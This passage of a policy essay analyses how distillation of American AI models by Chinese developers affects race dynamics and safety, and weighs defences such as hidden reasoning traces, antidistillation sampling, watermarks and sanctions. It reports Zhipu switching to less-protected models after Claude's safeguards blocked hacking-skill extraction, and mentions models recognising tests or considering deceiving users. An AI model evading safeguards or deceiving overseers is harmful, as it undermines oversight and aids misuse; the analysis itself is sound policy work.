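| 0.5 | 0% | 7% | 40% |

Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster by 30 to 40 percentage points. A more realistic case is that leakage shortens a nine-month lead to seven months. If the capability gap is proportional to the lead in months, the middle column applies to this case, and the increase is 7 to 17 points.

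Even that probably overstates the effect, because in this model the leader drops every precaution it can't take without losing its lead. A real developer keeps some precautions however close its rivals are, because laws, customers or its own staff require them. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Leakage could also increase the number of teams, since a capable open-weight model gives newcomers a starting point. If enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The chance rises because, with more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

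### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the average chance of disaster in two examples with two teams each, calculated from the paper's formulas.

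| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win, so it has less reason to do so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When both teams know both capabilities, they take risks if the two are close. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the teams' enmity and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

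AI developers are somewhere between the last two rows. Anyone can test a rival's public model on the day it comes out, but not models the rival hasn't released.

The highest score always wins in this model, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. They let k stand for a state's capability minus its safety, and gave state i a chance of beating state j of

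e^(m·k_i) ÷ (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. Risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners brings a bigger advantage. Knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it, but only when m is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, knowing becomes more dangerous above about m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

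They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and moving faster. AI developers are arguably closer to the later stage, because they have good reason to expect that more computing power will produce a better model. It is much less clear that a small lead decides who wins.

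Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either the winner's or the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. This is realistic for AI, since a follower releases its models even when it is behind. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own precautions protect it less. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both states' precautions affect safety equally, each state chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This figure assumes the state would not have chosen complete safety in the winner-only case.

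### When catching up makes a rival more careful

A state that lags behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022 draft) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time, each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. A laggard that wants to compete at once must deploy its most powerful version, which it understands less well.

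In one example, a state that deploys a technology at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. After catching up, it understands the technology better and can deploy something equally powerful with only a 1% chance of disaster. A desperate laggard may take the larger risk while it is behind and the smaller one after it catches up, so catching up lowers the overall danger.

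A close race is less dangerous only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race is more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because the laggard then doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up.

The reassuring version of the model fits leakage badly because it assumes that a state that catches up also learns how to use the technology safely. A developer that distils a rival's model gains some of its capabilities without learning how the rival tested or controlled it, and the copied model may lose some safeguards. The developer could therefore match its rival's capabilities while still taking the risks of one that is behind. The accused Chinese developers presumably understand their models better than a pure copier would, but copying doesn't give them the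 caution that Stafford and colleagues expect from a competitor that has caught up.

### When close rivals can agree

Governments could avoid some of this danger by agreeing to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, examines when pausing would be in each country's own interest. It assumes that racing to build an AI far more capable than people carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two countries are nearly level, each is strongly tempted to race before the other does. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, they would rather pause together, but each still has to trust the other. When one country is far ahead, it may want to pause while the country behind keeps racing.

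Developers can also become more cautious once a follower catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In one kind of equilibrium, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research.

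Whether this works depends partly on the hazard, a measure of how quickly racing is likely to cause disaster. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level can't keep to the safe pace. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed in all circumstances is not an equilibrium. Between those limits, the firms could either keep to the safe pace or race.

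Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead will slow down if it expects its rival to slow down later too. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it will race as well, because racing is worth 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5%. The leader's beliefs about the follower therefore matter as much as the gap between them.

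*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), considers a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind poses too little threat to make the leader offer anything, while one that is almost level presumably won't give up its chance of winning. Leakage could undermine the bargain even when the gap is the right size, because a laggard that already copies the leader's models has less reason to accept limits in exchange for help.

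Any agreement also has to leave each side time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A follower with the leader's computing power and no diffusion would close the same gap in 4.4 months. Deterring this second follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the example.

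A rival that has kept up mostly by copying is therefore easier to make an agreement with than an equally advanced rival that has kept up on its own. But stopping the copying would also help by giving the leader more time. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time. If the leader used all of its available time to pause and do safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%.

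These figures are illustrative. Gan took the lag, the catch-up time and a 75% chance of catastrophe without a slowdown from a scenario by AI Futures Project, and he himself chose the value each country places on winning. Diffusion as he defines it also includes far more than distillation, so closing false accounts would add much less than 2.9 months.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

Most of these models of a race assume that the first state or company to reach a fixed finish gets a large prize. The AI industry has had no such finish so far. Several companies have overtaken each other, and customers can switch when a better AI model appears. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner gives countries more room for a pause that both would want to keep. Believing that the winner takes everything can therefore make a race more dangerous, whether or not the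 belief is true.

The best argument that it could become true is that AI may speed up AI research. Gan's scenario shows why timing would matter. It begins when AI can automate the programming in AI research, ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and lasts 18 months at full speed. Over that range, better models make research ten times as productive, and growing computing power speeds it up further. The leader covers about 3% of the distance in the first two months and about 40% in the last two.

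A rival that stayed two months behind would thus be close to the leader at the beginning and very far behind at the end. Most of this difference comes from the assumption about research productivity. If productivity stayed constant and the whole period still took 18 months, the last two months would cover only about 17% of the distance.

By 2026, AI models were doing some of the work of building AI, including at Alibaba and MiniMax, if the accounts of their methods are accurate. This supports the idea that a better model can help a developer build the next one.

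However, followers also had capable models to help them. Speeding up low-level code is useful work for an AI developer, and Kimi K3 solved almost 90% as many of these tasks as GPT-6 Astra. If the gap were similar on other research tasks, a developer using Kimi K3 would get most of the help available from the best American model. The gap may be larger, though, because Chinese models have done much worse on hard, unfamiliar problems. A developer also needs chips to run the experiments that AI proposes.

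If self-improvement does take off, leakage may affect the result less than the argument suggests, because the leader would have strong reasons to keep its best research model private. Earlier leakage might still help a rival's own models start speeding up its research sooner, but after that, the rival's chips and researchers would matter more than leakage.

A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead, either. In Gan's main example, a follower secretly breaks a 36-month pause and gets ahead of the leader, which is still paused. But the leader has more computing power, and when it restarts on schedule it still reaches the end of the scenario first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead of a few months could be decisive, but only if the follower can use it straight away, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

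### Power through adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the countries that gain most from the most important technologies are the ones that adopt them widely, which are not always the ones that invent them or dominate the newest industry. He says these technologies, such as electricity and computing, have many uses and take decades to spread, so he thinks people who look for a decisive invention misunderstand how countries gain power.

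One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead in chemicals, but American companies spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of trained engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip but didn't overtake the United States. Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers across the American economy.

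If he is right about AI, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Two months is less than 1% of the 20 years that a technology might take to spread through an economy. The outcome depends on whether businesses, hospitals and government offices can afford a good enough model, have people who know how to use it, and change the way they work.

Leakage could still matter if it helps Chinese developers offer good models cheaply, because more businesses in China and elsewhere could then adopt them. The Chinese officials who encourage distillation to make AI affordable for factories seem to have this benefit in mind. But adoption also requires chips to run the models for every user, and distilling Claude more thoroughly wouldn't have solved Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity.

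The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI could speed up its own development in a way that electricity didn't. A company that automates AI research can use its model in its own laboratory within weeks, without waiting for the whole economy to adopt it. Ding's account is the better guide as long as AI mainly makes ordinary work more productive, but it would be a poor one if most progress came from AI systems improving their successors, which nobody can yet rule out.

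### What armed forces gain

Ding and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They compared AI with electricity, whose military effects were broad but slow to arrive. An army has to buy equipment, test it, retrain its people and change how it plans operations. If that takes five years, starting with a model seven months behind the best will probably make little difference. A force would usually gain more from better integration than from a newer model when translating intercepted messages, planning supplies or sorting drone photographs.

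Hacking is an exception, because an attacker can use a new ability almost at once. The leading American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on the ExploitBench hacking test. A gap like that could let one side break into systems that the other can't yet. It also gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before more attackers have the same ability.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month. After six months, 53% are left, and after eight months, 43%. If leakage lets a hostile state acquire a hacking ability after six months instead of eight, it will find about a quarter more weaknesses to attack. A small change in the lag is therefore most likely to have military consequences in cyber operations, although providers' restrictions make advanced hacking skills harder to copy than ordinary programming skills.

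States outside the race compare themselves with their neighbours rather than with the United States. A government with no leading AI company can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on its own machines, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. For the price of hardware and staff, it gets a model several months behind the best. This could give it a considerable advantage over a neighbour that has nothing similar, but the advantage disappears if both download the same model. Leakage contributes to this advantage only to the extent that it improves open-weight models.

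Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Stafford and colleagues point out that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons created by the US government. They also note that stealing a cyberweapon's code gives the thief a usable weapon, while a physical weapon still has to be built from the stolen design. A state that wants to use an open-weight model for hacking similarly has little left to build, though the model is not itself a weapon.

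Deploying AI hastily may be a greater military danger than a shift in the balance of power. An AI system that analyses intelligence might wrongly conclude that an enemy is about to attack and recommend striking first. Stafford and colleagues cite an argument that such mistakes are most likely just after AI makes a new capability possible. A government that thinks its lead is disappearing has more reason to deploy during that period. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race, especially between the United States and China, will intensify as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) gets closer.

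### When belief in a leak is enough

A government or company responds to the lead it thinks it has. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1961, when the United States learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than a thousand.

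The formula for a lead's effect on safety supports the same warning, because it implies that a false belief in leakage does as much damage as real leakage of the same size. If enmity is 1 and the leader's true lead is 0.6, it can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes that copying has cut its lead to 0.3, it will choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster will rise from 40% to 70%.

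Accusations can also add to the danger by increasing enmity. With a lead of 0.6, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 25%, even if neither side becomes more capable. If Chinese officials believe, as their embassy has said, that the distillation claims are an attack on China's development, they may expect a dominant America to be more hostile and be willing to take greater risks to prevent that dominance.

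Fear of leakage can also make a developer more secretive, which protects its models but makes it harder for rivals to trust it. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when firms keep new models hidden for a time before deploying them. In their earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of current profit if both keep to the safe pace. A firm that breaks away gets only about 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but this figure approaches 0.417 as the delay grows, so a long enough delay makes breaking away more profitable than keeping to the safe pace. Withholding the best models from the public could therefore slow copying but also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. Letting trusted inspectors see the hidden models would avoid some of this conflict.

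Governments and their advisers have openly cited rivals as a reason to move quickly. Stafford and Trager quote the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which said in its final report that the country "must win the AI competition". Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion pursuing it.

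OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its own safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is good evidence that competitors can affect a developer's safety commitments. But the clause applies regardless of how the rival built its system, so a model built without distillation could have the same effect.

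Although rivalry has pushed companies towards relaxing their commitments, close competitors have also publicly supported restraint. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The companies would sacrifice little by voicing support until they had to delay a model that a rival was ready to sell, but their support is consistent with the idea that companies will accept restraint more readily if they expect their rivals to do the same.

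## What restrictions on access could achieve

Ending leakage completely would lengthen a follower's lag only by the amount leakage now shortens it, which on the evidence so far is a few weeks to a few months. No available restriction would end leakage completely. Under most restrictions, rivals could still buy the same material at a higher price, which would lengthen their lag only if they collected less or had to wait.

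The price would have to rise a long way before buying exchanges stopped making sense. In the earlier example, Alibaba paid an invented price of five cents for each of 151 million exchanges and spent $1 billion a year on building models. If the exchanges brought its next model forward by two months, they were worth about two months of spending, or $167 million. On those assumptions, buying them would make sense at up to about $1.10 each, 22 times the invented price.

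### Hiding the reasoning

If a developer hides the reasoning trace or shows only a summary, customers still get the same answer, but a rival that trains on that answer has to find another way to teach its model the missing steps.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared removing the reasoning with other ways of altering a model's replies. The teacher answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, coding and general conversation. Jiang altered the replies in nine ways and trained a copy of the same student on each version. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of change. The last column gives the relative fall in the teacher's own mathematics score, which is what honest customers would lose.

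| Change to the replies | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, coding (%) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | None |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 24% |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that hurt the student badly, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is harder to protect because a program contains its own solution logic. That is a problem for providers, since the largest alleged campaigns sought software engineering skills. But the coding test consisted of short functions, and in the web-agent experiment described earlier, a student did somewhat worse on longer tasks when it couldn't see the teacher's reasoning.

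The last column exaggerates what customers lose when a provider hides a trace. Jiang's teacher model had no separate hidden reasoning, so removing its working left little of the reply, and the model's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Hiding a commercial reasoning model's trace doesn't make its answers worse, because the model still does the reasoning before it answers.

Anthropic says Chinese developers have recovered reasoning traces at scale even though the traces were hidden. Showing only a summary doesn't protect much either if the rival then uses reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues showed for small models in mathematics. Hiding the trace therefore adds work and expense for a capable rival, but probably doesn't delay it by much.

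Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning trace makes the model harder to check. A customer who can read the trace may notice that a confident answer depends on a wrong assumption, or that an agent deleted a file because it had misread an instruction. Outside researchers can look for signs that a model recognised a test or considered deceiving a user. A trace isn't a complete account of the model's reasoning, but it often contains clues that the answer lacks. Summaries can leave out important steps or invent new ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem as a reason to look for other defences.

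Hiding full reasoning traces also has a benefit unrelated to rivals. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly keep a model from exposing passwords and access keys that appear in its reasoning. A provider could keep that benefit, and restore some of what outside researchers have lost, by showing the traces only to those it has vetted.

### Making a trace harder to learn from

Instead of hiding the trace, a provider could publish it in a form that makes poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also makes a copy of the stand-in and adjusts the copy's weights slightly to make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. For each possible next token x, it then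 calculates

harm(x) = [log p(x | worse copy) − log p(x | stand-in)] ÷ ε,

where ε is the size of the adjustment. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the stand-in does, training on that token should make a student worse too. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

p(x | teacher) × e^(λ × harm(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the defence.

If the teacher could continue a solution in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40% and harm scores of −1 and +1, a λ of 0.5 would change the probabilities to 36% and 64%. The customer loses nothing if both continuations lead to the right answer. But at higher values of λ, the teacher starts to pick tokens it would otherwise almost never use, and the text becomes incoherent.

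In Savani and colleagues' experiment, the teacher model still got 70% of the answers right while producing reasoning traces that left a student model worse than before distillation. Simply making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when its accuracy fell to 20%. But a drop to 70% is still a large loss for a paying customer. In a later test on school mathematics problems, the method lowered the same teacher's score from 91% to 72%. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of each trace had no meaningful content.

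The student can also recover through reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tried the method at three strengths, which lowered their teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions were almost as good as one trained on clean traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which left the teacher too weak to be useful for distillation. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss.

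Later methods edit the trace after the teacher finishes, so the final answer stays the same. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses a second model to rewrite the trace. The researchers had another model propose rewriting instructions and kept those that most harmed several stand-in students. Training on the rewritten traces cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original ones. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students even worse.

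The teacher's accuracy appeared to improve, by about 22% on harder mathematics, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A frontier developer probably wouldn't get this gain, because the rewriting model was much larger than the teacher (120 billion parameters compared with 7 billion) and a frontier developer doesn't have a much stronger model to correct its best one.

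Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, edit the trace in three steps:

1. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton, a list of the main claims showing which depend on which.
2. A program merges neighbouring claims, so that the separate steps are harder to make out.
3. The teacher turns the result back into prose, following instructions to write densely and leave out intermediate working, and the original answer goes at the end.

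The table gives their results as the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. DOGe is an earlier method that retrains the teacher's last layer.

| Defence | Teacher | Llama-3.2-3B student | Qwen2.5-1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7 | 19.0 | 11.2 |

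Answer-then-Edit roughly doubles the cost of processing a request. An AI judge rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, compared with a drop of 27% to 47% for antidistillation sampling. But a trace can read naturally and still be useless for checking the answer. Li and colleagues applied cognitive load theory, which helps teachers present material so that people can learn it easily, in reverse. Edits that make a solution hard for a student model to learn will probably make it hard for a person to follow too. The Qwen student's 11% is not far above the 6% it scored in a separate experiment after training on bare answers, so the editing seems to remove most of what a student could learn from the trace.

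Hartman and colleagues worry that a rival could recognise spoiled reasoning traces and discard them. Their method deletes some of the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those in which the model expresses doubt, makes a plan or checks its work, but leaves the answer unchanged. Models trained on the traces performed worse as the researchers deleted more sentences. On harder mathematics problems, an AI judge rated the traces 4.62 out of 5 before any deletions, 4.34 after up to five and 2.56 after up to thirty.

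The edits to the traces are easier to detect than the paper's title suggests. Deleting up to five sentences made the text 24% harder for a language model to predict, compared with 7% at most for antidistillation sampling on the same problems. The method also removes the sentences a careful reader would most want to see, such as "Wait, I made a mistake." Without that line, a customer will think the model was more certain than it was.

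Hartman and colleagues mention a different proposal that would affect individual customers much less. The provider would link the random choices behind its replies, so that similar questions from different accounts got related replies. An honest customer would notice nothing, but a rival with thousands of accounts would get less variety and so learn less about the teacher's probabilities. In the earlier example, asking "What is 17 × 6?" a hundred times would no longer reveal how often the teacher gives each wrong answer. However, the rival could still collect a single good solution to each hard problem, which would still be valuable.

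Researchers have tested the editing methods only on small student models, which they did not train further after distillation. Experiments on antidistillation sampling give good reason to doubt that the damage to a student would survive a rival's own reinforcement learning, although editing removes more information than sampling does. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that how effective a defence looks depends on how many queries the rival can make, what other data it has and how it can use the interface. The paper warns that a company could use a weak defence to show that it complies with regulations. Lawmakers who want to require such defences should therefore specify what kind of rival the defences have to stop.

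Preventing copying also conflicts with serving customers, and better engineering won't easily remove that conflict. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a rival collecting proofs to train on. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a provider can't withhold steps from one without withholding them from the other, and that customers would switch to a competitor whose model was easier to use. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges the same conflict while trying to reduce it. For now, these measures look more likely to make copying expensive than to lengthen the lag.

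### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark could help prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In the version tested in the trace-rewriting research, the provider picks an arbitrary trigger and a matching response, and works the pair into 10% of its traces. A student model that trains on those traces learns the association. The provider can later give the trigger to a model it suspects and see whether it gives the response.

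With five test questions, the researchers detected the watermark in every trial on a student model with 8 billion parameters and in 98% of trials on the Qwen student, but in only 55% on a small Llama model. With twenty questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials on each of the three. The false alarm rate was 2% or less. An older method that replaces words with synonyms was useless as evidence, because with five questions it gave false alarms in at least 76% of trials on models that had copied nothing.

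Attempts to remove the watermark left it detectable and made the student model worse at mathematics. But the researchers measured false alarms by repeatedly querying a few models that hadn't been trained on the watermarked output, and a court or sanctions office would want tests on many unrelated models. They also didn't test whether the watermark survives extensive reinforcement learning. A provider that hides its reasoning traces would have to put the watermark in the answers or summaries instead.

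Even a perfect test would prove only that a model had learned from watermarked text, not how its developer obtained the text. DeepSeek says it picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages, and Thinking Machines trained on an open model that may have learned from Claude. Either company's models could carry a watermark even if the company had never opened a false account. A watermark would be much more convincing evidence alongside account records. Bessent's claim that officials were finding American watermarks on Chinese models would be more credible if the government published its test and false-alarm rate.

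Watermarks would affect the lag only indirectly, by making copying easier to punish, and only if governments were willing to act on the evidence.

### Limiting who can use a model

Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many queries, because thousands of related requests may reveal what a customer intends to do with the answers, while a single request rarely does. This could also catch a rival that uses a provider's model to grade its own model's answers, which editing reasoning traces wouldn't prevent. But large campaigns spread their requests over many accounts in different places, and providers seem mostly to recognise the pattern afterwards. Alibaba's exchanges continued after Anthropic had reported them to the Senate.

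Companies enforce regional bans, such as Anthropic's on China, with phone, payment and identity checks. Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a cybersecurity newsletter republished by Lawfare, that the market for resold access will survive anything short of an outright ban. Suppliers specialise in getting past each kind of check, and some recruit people in poor countries to complete identity checks in person. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists pay for resold access, so the market doesn't depend on the companies that distil.

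Access through this market also costs 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers use up free trial credits, split one subscription among several customers and sometimes pass off a weaker model as Claude. They also sell their customers' logs, which developers can buy without having an account that Anthropic could close.

Uren makes a strong case that these resellers will survive, but restrictions could still reduce how much they sell. The effect on the lag depends on how quickly the benefit of extra material diminishes. Suppose a rival gets no benefit from its first 10,000 agent transcripts, and each tenfold increase after that saves it the same amount of time. Assuming fifty exchanges per transcript, as before, Alibaba collected about 3 million transcripts. Blocking 90% of them would still leave about 60% of the time saved, so if the whole collection was worth two months, the lag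 would grow by only about three and a half weeks. These assumptions are invented, but returns probably do diminish in some way, which makes partial enforcement less effective than the number of blocked exchanges suggests.

Stricter identity checks would also burden honest customers, especially small companies and researchers abroad, and they wouldn't prevent the misuse of genuine accounts. Anthropic describes an unrelated hacking case in which criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The regional ban may help distillation, because it sends ordinary Chinese customers to the same resellers the developers use, and the added traffic makes the developers' requests harder to detect. Selling Claude legally in China, with checks, would shrink the resellers' market, but it would also let Chinese developers openly buy at least some access.

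Companies can make evasion harder by sharing what they learn, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do. If one company identifies a reseller's network addresses or payment details, the others can close its accounts before it switches to new ones. This does little harm to honest users, unless the companies share personal information carelessly or block someone by mistake. It also gives each company less reason to leave the expense of checking customers to its competitors.

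Anthropic's account of Zhipu illustrates why providers need to coordinate. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked such requests, and turned to less protected models, including one from another American developer. Since training on a weaker model's outputs often works as well as training on the best model's, moving to an older model may not have set Zhipu back much. The move would matter more for the hardest attacks, which an older model can't demonstrate.

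Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of most defences applied to individual replies, but they think blocking requests in a dangerous field is a sensible trade-off. Most customers never need advanced hacking help, and those who do, such as people testing their own company's security, could apply for special access. Blocking is the most likely of the measures that leave a model on sale to keep a rival behind for longer, though only in the restricted field and only if other leading providers do the same.

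Withdrawing a model would do more to prevent distillation. Uren thinks the temporary US export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese developers from distilling them, but only because the controls effectively stopped everyone from using the models. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. A longer ban would have cost Anthropic its revenue from the models and denied its customers access to them, while extending the lead over Chinese developers by at most a few months.

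### What the law covers

Terms of service give a provider a clear reason to close an account, but they are much less useful in court. The contract is with whoever opened the account, who may be a reseller using a false name. A developer that buys conversation records second-hand may never have accepted the terms. Even if an American provider won its case, it might have to collect damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

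Copyright is poorly suited to restricting the use of model outputs because it protects the way someone expresses an idea, not a skill or a method of solving problems. American courts have also refused to recognise copyright in work with no human author, and AI companies' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the output. The companies have also argued in other lawsuits that training on people's copyrighted writing is lawful, which would complicate a copyright claim of their own.

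Trade-secret law comes closer to covering distillation. US federal law forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Answers that any customer can buy are hardly secret. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify, because the provider took steps to withhold them and the rival may have lied about its identity. The American warning in Chengdu that collecting outputs could "in some cases" be theft is therefore easier to defend than a claim that all distillation is theft. Courts haven't settled whether distillation can violate trade-secret law.

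Congress could define illicit distillation in law. A House bill introduced in April 2026, H.R. 8283, targets the extraction of capabilities from closed models (cited in Hartman et al.), and Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have their own bill. A good law would concentrate on false accounts, evasion of bans and organised resale, because a ban on training with model outputs would also cover ordinary research and much of what American developers do. The law would be easiest to enforce against resellers, payment companies and cloud providers with business in the United States. It would affect developers that stay in China mainly through higher prices.

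### Sanctions and talks with China

The White House's first response, in April, was mild. It offered to share information with companies, help them develop good practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren mocked this last offer as a promise to think about acting. Bessent has since threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company with goods, software and technology covered by the export rules.

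Such a penalty could deter a company even if it rarely got caught. Using the invented figures from earlier, Alibaba's exchanges were worth $167 million and cost about $7.5 million. If Alibaba thought it had a 10% chance of punishment, any penalty that cost it more than about $1.6 billion would make the exchanges not worth the risk. A loss that large is plausible for Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and operates in the United States, as Anthropic pointed out to Congress. DeepSeek has much less to lose in America, so the same threat would deter it less.

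The Entity List would mainly cut a company off from American technology, including chips. It doesn't stop a reseller from passing on Claude's answers. If a listed company then fell further behind, losing chips might explain more of the change than losing outputs.

The US government has been reluctant to use the list. Uren cites Reuters reporting that the administration planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. China has promised countermeasures, so punishing distillation could also damage trade unrelated to AI. Uren agrees that punishing particular companies is more promising than chasing resellers, but he doubts that the administration will risk it. If companies don't expect the government to carry out its threat, the threat won't change how much they copy.

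China could do more against resellers than the United States can, because many of them and their customers are within its jurisdiction. Chinese officials in Chengdu were reportedly open to acting against actual theft, so the two governments might agree on a narrow rule against stolen credentials and false identities without settling whether training on a rival's answers is legitimate. Beijing would have little reason to enforce the rule strictly, since Chinese developers benefit from the reselling and Chinese officials encourage distillation for industry. It might do so in return for a concession such as easier access to American technology. If that included more advanced chips, the deal could shorten the Chinese lag that the United States was trying to preserve.
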